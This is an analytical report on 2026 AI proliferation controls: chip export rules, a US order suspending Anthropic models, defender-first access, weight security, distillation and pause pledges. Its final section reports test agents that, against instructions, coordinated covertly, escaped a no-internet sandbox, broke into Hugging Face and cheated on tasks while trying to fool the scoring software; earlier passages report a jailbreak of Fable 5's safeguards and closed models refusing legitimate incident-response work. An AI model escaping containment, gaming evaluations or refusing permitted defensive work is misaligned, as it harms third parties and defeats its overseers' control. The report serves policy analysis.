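In November 2026 the department restricted the renting of chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives companies based in China or another restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 15,824, so the limit is about 760 H100s.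 According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre has already installed, if the centre starts renting them to restricted customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that a supplier must assume a data centre is over the limit if it won't say who its customers are. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company.

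This limit mainly restrains companies trying to keep up with the frontier and hardly affects anyone content with an existing open model. A Chinese developer that rented 760 H100s could repeat the training run that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5 in a little over seven months, compared with three months on 1,900 chips. If it rented 760 H200s, which get the same score as H100s, it could run 47 copies of Kimi K3 at 16 chips each.

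### How many chips got through, and what difference it made

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The $160 million smuggling network that US prosecutors broke up in 2025 gives a firmer figure for a small part of the trade. At about $31,000 per H100, that sum would have bought roughly 5,000 chips, more than twice what a developer would need to train a model like Kimi K2.5 in three months.

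If the middle estimate is right, smugglers brought in nearly 160,000 chips in one year, and 160,000 H100s could have trained Grok 4 in three months. But smugglers sell to many buyers, who would have to pool their chips to train a model of that size. Even when smugglers evade them, controls can therefore make it hard to assemble a frontier cluster, as Toner hoped, but they may not prevent developers from training models a few months behind the frontier.

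Chinese models have stayed several months behind the frontier. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in May 2026, and in July it found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model about six months older, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that chip controls backfired. The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening, and they suspect that the controls sped this up by forcing Chinese companies to build cheaper, open and self-sufficient technology. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. When the US government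 approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, to steer demand towards Chinese chipmakers.

The narrowing gap is weak evidence for this because nobody has observed how large the gap would have been without the controls. Suppose Chinese models are now six months behind. The controls gained four months if the gap would otherwise have been two months, but nothing if it would have been six months anyway. Chinese developers also had help from rented and smuggled chips, published research and distillation, and the Chinese government was trying to build its own chip industry years before 2022. The OpenRouter figure comes from developers who can switch models easily and care a good deal about price, so it is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

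Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 is better evidence, but it supports both sides. It suggests that the Chinese government now values self-reliance enough to accept slower progress. But Graylin and Rosenwasser also say that the H200 outperforms the chips available from Chinese makers, so after more than three years of controls, Chinese developers who relied on domestic suppliers still had worse hardware.

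The controls may also have encouraged open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve their users and train their next models at the same time. This gives them a good reason to publish their weights and let others supply the hardware to run the models. If this is an important motive, American policy has slowed China's frontier developers somewhat but made them more likely to publish their weights.

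### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

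Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently telephoned someone in the administration. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

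The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor flaws, all already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

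Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find them, and that every model tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government published no technical evidence against it. If Anthropic is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could get from Moonshot, a Chinese company.

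Some observers suspected retaliation, because earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. One critic, writing in War on the Rocks, set that suspicion aside and raised an objection that holds even if Amazon was right: the government had no trusted process for testing such a claim, so it ended up taking one company's word over another's.

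On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the order. Four days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve sets of questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the Commerce Department had judged them all by the same standard. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

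### Whether using a model is an export

American export law covers information as well as goods. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without the usual public notice. It has used such letters to stop sales of chips to China.

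Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that this risk had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but calls it unprecedented to apply the second power to every foreign person in every country.

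The harder problem for the government was that users never receive the model's weights or source code. They send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back. The department's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

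The government could argue that selling access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a foreign laboratory can use the model's answers to distil it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by comparing the model to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rules still exclude that version. The comparison is good, although distilling a model may be much easier than reconstructing a large program.

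Rozenshtein suggests a better theory, that some of the model's answers could be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's safeguards didn't work, which was in dispute. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, with the legal question still open.

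### What the order gained and cost

To get its models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic passes those requests to the older Opus 4.8. The company promised to let the government test its most capable models and their safeguards before release, to report serious ways around those safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

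The order probably also influenced companies that did not receive one. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review and expressly created no licensing requirement. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary such a review can be when the government has just shown that it can also issue orders.

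R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. The June order complicates that claim, because Lutnick stopped a piece of software from being used anywhere in the world within hours. He could do this because the software ran only on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it cut off Americans too because nobody could tell them apart. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship, which would make another such order more selective and give the company more personal data.

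Most customers could still use Anthropic's older models, so they lost only what Fable 5 added. The security teams using Mythos 5 lost more. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries' cyber capabilities suffered. The order did badly by Commey's test, because it delayed defenders for two weeks or more while attackers could get the disputed ability from other models. The result would have been very different if the technique had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, since nobody could have downloaded an equivalent.

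The order also showed foreign customers that Washington could cut them off. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that America's ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt its own AI companies and the economies that depended on them. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model free of export control risk. Z.ai must have started developing GLM-5.2 before the order, but the order gave it a selling point. Nobody has counted how many customers moved to open models as a result, but if many did, the government's use of its power over hosted models will have reduced the number of users it can reach.

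### Where control remains after publication

American export rules generally exclude software that its maker has published, partly to protect free speech. Congress could change that, but a new law would not recall the copies people already have. In June Lutnick needed to write to only one company, but a letter to Moonshot about Kimi K3 would accomplish nothing even if Moonshot wanted to comply, because it could not recall those copies either.

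Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, several of which come before a model is published. A government can restrict the chips used for training, as the United States does, or the data centres that rent them out. It can try to stop distillation by making closed developers check their customers or by punishing the copiers. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, floated sanctions for distillation after Kimi K3 appeared. The government of the country where the developer works can also require tests or forbid the release.

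After a model is published, a government can still pressure cloud companies, websites that host its files, and large customers. Global Times (2026) reported that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The order may protect the agencies' data, but it does not stop attackers from using a DeepSeek model against them.

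The United States has given up one of its earlier controls. When the Commerce Department formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November, it also removed the listed control on closed model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Five months earlier, the department had treated a foreigner's conversation with Fable 5 as an export. After the rescission, it had no standing rule against exporting the model's weights, although it could presumably restrict their export by sending another letter.

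The European Union regulates AI developers by setting conditions for access to its market. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that may pose a systemic risk must assess that risk, test the model against attack and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall of a hosted model could work much as the June order did, but to stop an open-weight model from spreading, the Commission would have to act before publication. The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if it falls below the law's computing threshold, as several leading Chinese open models do.

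### China's choice

The Chinese government has the most direct control over the strongest open-weight models, because Chinese companies make them. Webster has no doubt that it could stop those companies from releasing weights, and infers that it did not regard GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Developers must already pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering AI to the public in China, and more than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

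In a speech on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source. The second of his four points called for security and controllability, and he closed by appealing for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks that listeners who concluded the government had decided in favour of open source missed these passages. He points out that a 2023 Chinese regulation already gives equal weight to development and security. He thinks the government wants both and has not decided what to do when they conflict.

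Open releases have so far benefited China considerably and caused it few political problems. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and staff, and undercut American companies' prices. Webster doubts that Beijing will end them for fear of dissidents, because anyone who used a model to organise opposition would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor what users say. He thinks hacking is a more likely reason for Beijing to change its policy. UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking, so Beijing may not yet have had to consider such a change.

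There are signs that China is preparing to restrict foreign access to its open models. In July, officials led by the commerce ministry were reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about limits on sending model weights and training data abroad, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. In October, a proposal for new export controls surprised the industry. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads it as a signal that Beijing can shut off the supply, not as a decision to do so. The same month, Amazon's cloud service made Zhipu's GLM-5.3 generally available. The countries and start-ups that have built on Chinese models would lose the most from a closure, and CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examines the implications for them.

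If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, that could delay the spread of new capabilities more than the American controls have. Everyone relying on open models would have to wait for the next-best open developer to match each new frontier model, which might lengthen Toner's adaptation buffer by months. The extra delay would last only until a capable developer in another country decided to publish.

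## What developers' own restrictions have achieved

Some leading AI companies restrict their models without a government order. They release models with risky abilities to selected customers first, protect their model weights, try to block distillation, and occasionally stop training or cancel a release. These restrictions don't bind competitors, so at best they give defenders more time.

### Giving defenders the model first

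In February 2019 OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026 it announced that 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model for defence. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised them up to $100 million worth of free use so that they could repair their software before other developers had equally capable models.

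In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which brought the total to roughly 200 organisations. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools. The gap is less serious than it looks because a repair to a widely used browser protects everyone who installs it, though it does little for a hospital with badly configured machines.

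Access widened again in August. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service that gives business customers a list of flaws and suggested patches but doesn't let them give the model their own instructions. This compromise is promising because customers who can't ask for an attack need little vetting. In October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic replaced its earlier programmes with three tiers. One covers defensive work such as analysing malware, another adds authorised break-ins, and the least restricted is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight systems. Anthropic and the US government vet that group together.

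### What the defenders fixed

Mozilla had the clearest success. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. CNA reports that by July they had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds. That number comes from a survey of some of the partners and counts flaws found, whether or not they were fixed.

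There is better information about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, and these are the ones for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review | 5,087 |
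| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

So maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted fewer repairs. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives his September count of Anthropic's public ledger as 202. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by November he had counted 217, only 15 more. Anthropic did not respond to Poireault before publication, and it isn't clear why Garrity's count is so much lower.

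The model finds flaws faster than people can deal with them. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, and write and test a patch. For open-source software, that person is often a volunteer. By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The reports also vary in quality. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool cURL, received 45 of them. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity.

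Companies repairing their own code did much better, even with a model that anyone could buy. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times the number of known open-source repairs by November. The flaws may have been easier, so this is not a fair comparison of the two models. Still, the result suggests that having staff who can change the code matters at least as much as early access to the best model. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since in August it offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source projects.

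In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders needed to check its claims. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He may be right, but exploiting flaws is a separate skill, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks.

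### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but a handful of people in a private chat group reportedly got in on the day the model was announced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used details from an earlier leak to guess where the model was hosted. They still had access two weeks later, though they had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic was investigating, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

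David Lindner, the head of security at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. For example, if 5,000 people can use a model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that none of them does is under 1%. Lindner also said, without offering evidence, that China must already have breached the model. The chat group never had the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

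The partners' exclusive lead over other companies lasted a few weeks. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which AISI also found to be a large jump in hacking ability. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with its hacking abilities blocked.

The lead over people who rely on downloadable models lasted much longer. No open model had matched Mythos Preview at hacking by July, and in October the best one was six to seven months behind the frontier. If the same lag applies to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent was due around November. Anthropic was slightly more optimistic in June, when it expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. A seven-month head start is useful to Mozilla, but the volunteers with a backlog of reports had time to repair about an eighth of the flaws. In Commey's model of defender-first periods, only completed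 repairs count.

### Selling the model but not its hacking skills

OpenAI instead divided access to GPT-6 Astra according to what people wanted to do with it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated it the company's first "Critical" model for hacking. That means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In September OpenAI began releasing Astra to ordinary customers in a version that refuses advanced hacking work. The slow rollout annoyed users, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

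At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's full hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that they included the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. Daybreak Red, a less restricted tier, is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission. In November, some of its customers got a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on one test of remote attacks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused them all.

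OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Including patches addresses the problem that held up Anthropic's programme, although somebody still has to check that they work.

Since the public got Astra soon after the testers did, the testers' advantage lasts only as long as OpenAI's blocks work. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every new trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would succeed more than half the time. Real attempts are not independent. OpenAI also runs classifiers and monitors accounts, so it might ban the attacker before he succeeds,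 a risk he would not face with an open model.

These blocks also stop defenders. In July, closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the break-in, and it had to use GLM-5.2 instead. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that mistook the investigation for an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates when OpenAI introduced a more permissive model for vetted users in August. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that by November security researchers were still complaining that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers using altered open models.

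Vetting can solve this for organisations that apply in time. Anthropic's defensive tier, for example, now covers incident response. But a company under attack can't wait for approval, and companies without much of a security team are the least likely to have applied beforehand.

### Protecting the weights

All this tiering is useless against someone who has the weights. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* grades a developer's security by the most capable attacker it could probably stop:

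1. amateurs
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies
5. the highest-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies

RAND judged the fifth level impossible at the time and thought that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Developers say little about how well they protect their models' weights, partly because the details would help a thief. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted protections meant to stop criminals and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that single the company out. Its target was therefore close to RAND's third security level. One of the measures limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At a limit of one megabyte a second, for example,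 a thief would need 18 days to copy a file the size of Kimi K3, but the connection could still carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second.

A developer can meet such a target on paper and still make simple mistakes. Fortune learned of Mythos from a database that Anthropic had left open to the public, and the chat group got in partly by guessing. Neither lapse exposed the weights, but a state agency would presumably try harder than a chat group.

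The theft of a model matters more the further that model is ahead of open ones. Stealing a frontier model gives the thief a lead of perhaps six months over someone who waits for a comparable open model. That lead could be very valuable to a state planning an attack or a laboratory trying to catch up, but a criminal who can do the job with an existing open model has no reason to steal a newer one.

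### Distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, about 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach.

None of the three immediately answered the charge in public. Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, replied that Anthropic had itself stolen training data on a huge scale. He had a point about consistency, since in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But his reply does not affect whether Anthropic's accusation is true, or how much the alleged copying helped the three.

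Training on these exchanges probably did more to improve particular skills than to drive the laboratories' general progress. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens in a large training run. But a few billion tokens of expert programming may be far more useful than the same amount of web text for training a model to work as an agent.

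The pattern of the accusations also counts against distillation as the main explanation. DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic detected, yet its V4-Pro was among the strongest open models in 2026. Z.ai, which made GLM-5.2, was not accused. Either company may have copied Anthropic's models without being detected, or copied another developer's model.

American officials have since made stronger claims. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who said that Moonshot distilled Fable to build Kimi K3. It also cites a September warning from the National Security Agency and others about "industrial-scale" distillation. The dates make it unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly by distilling Fable. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced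 K3. That much access could have improved a model in the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have done most of the work earlier.

Developers can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, limiting suspicious accounts and hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning. These measures also inconvenience honest customers. A laboratory that loses access to one company's model can try another's, which is one reason American developers want to share information about the copiers.

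### Promises to pause

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would be unable to do safety research at the frontier. It also cited RAND's finding about the highest level of security. Under such a promise, a company that could not achieve the required protection alone might have had to stop indefinitely.

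Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The condition makes sense for one company, because a company that stops while it is behind mostly leaves the work to others. But several companies are now within weeks or months of one another, so each can truthfully say it has no significant lead, and then none of them pauses. Anthropic also makes money by releasing models, which is a reason to be wary when it concludes that stopping would do no good.

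Within months, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work anyway. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it tightened the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It held back larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company also paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

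OpenAI went further in September, after another of its agents got around a restriction on internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

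These decisions show that a company will accept delay when its own systems misbehave, which threatens the company directly. They are weaker evidence that it would stop because of what customers or competitors might do. The pauses were also partial. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, about six weeks after announcing the September pause.

Whether such a pause slows the spread of AI depends on how the followers keep up. If they develop the same abilities independently, the pause won't delay them and will only narrow the leader's lead. If they depend on distilling the leader's models, cancelling a release delays them too, because distillation requires access to the model's outputs. People who think distillation explains most of China's progress should therefore be the most optimistic about what American companies could achieve by holding back.

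### The argument over open weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but not Anthropic, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. The signatories accepted that these models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that attackers already use advanced AI, that defenders need models of comparable ability, and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws.

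Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a blog post a few days later. He disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Anthropic's warnings about Mythos give a reason to limit the most dangerous models. If another developer releases an open model as good at hacking as Mythos without effective safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply, and nobody could withdraw the model. Limiting only models this dangerous could leave most open models unrestricted.

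The Hugging Face incident supports the letter, since an open model did a job that closed ones refused. It doesn't show that defenders need every model to be open, because a closed model with properly vetted access could have done the same job. Amodei has a stronger argument about safeguards, which people have repeatedly removed from published weights. But an American limit wouldn't apply to Chinese developers, who make the strongest open models and are therefore the most likely source of a downloadable Mythos. It might also leave American defenders relying on Chinese models even more than they do now.

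The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to any policy that favours closed models. It thinks the greater risk at present is to innovation and liberty, and that open models give users cheaper and more adaptable tools. Its account of the benefits is reasonable, but its argument was easier to accept when open models could do little harm. The institute doesn't explain what a government should do about a model that gives anyone who buys a few servers the skills of an expert hacker.

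Companies on both sides have a financial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free ones undercut its prices. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, while Microsoft and Google rent out the computers. OpenAI is courting customers for defensive cybersecurity, which Fortune describes as a critical source of revenue, so it has restricted access to sell as well as safety reasons for the restrictions. These interests don't make the companies' arguments wrong, but few of the companies have taken a position that would cost them much.

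American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours competition, proposes that Congress grant it to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. This would give developers an American alternative to the Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones.

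The institute admits that few models may qualify for release, because they would have to be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. The delay before release would also be hard to set. If Chinese open models are six months behind the frontier, an American laboratory that published its models after a year would be offering models six months behind the Chinese ones, and few developers would switch. If it published after four months, it would win customers but give defenders less time to prepare. The laboratory could hold back a model that the risk evaluation found dangerous, but its release schedule would then become unpredictable just when a Chinese competitor might publish an equivalent.

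## Incidents in which AI agents went beyond their permitted scope

Restricting a model's release protects outsiders only if the developer can control the model in its own laboratory. During 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were still testing broke into other organisations' computers. The developers had not meant the agents to attack those targets, and many of the victims noticed nothing until the developer contacted them.

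### How much an agent can do alone

The best-known measure of what an AI system can do without help is its time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. In simplified form, the curve is

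chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 12 hours and b equal to 1, for example, a model would complete 75% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 36-hour ones.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. That figure is speculative, though Anthropic reported that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours.

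A horizon of 12 hours describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent works alone, and agents usually finish faster than people do. The tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, and METR finds that models do worse on messier work. But the measure can understate what agents achieve together, because it scores each one separately. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents kept a project going for days by leaving their results for others to continue.

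An agent would be much harder to stop if it could copy itself onto computers outside its operator's control. To do this, it would have to obtain money or stolen access, find suitable machines, transfer its weights and start the copy running. Researchers at AISI found that success rates in controlled settings on some of the component skills rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Completing the whole sequence is much harder than completing one part, since an agent with an independent 60% chance at each of five steps would complete all five only about 8% of the time. A real developer's security would presumably lower those chances further.

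### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest known incident began in OpenAI's test systems, where the company was measuring how well several models could hack. It gave the models weaker safeguards than its public products have and no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. They found a way onto the internet and, on 11 July, broke into Hugging Face.

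The research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, although each was supposed to work separately, and that about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. But they had read a published description of the test and wrongly believed that the scoring software would reject answers obtained by cheating. They therefore spent days trying to learn how the software worked and fool it, but attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

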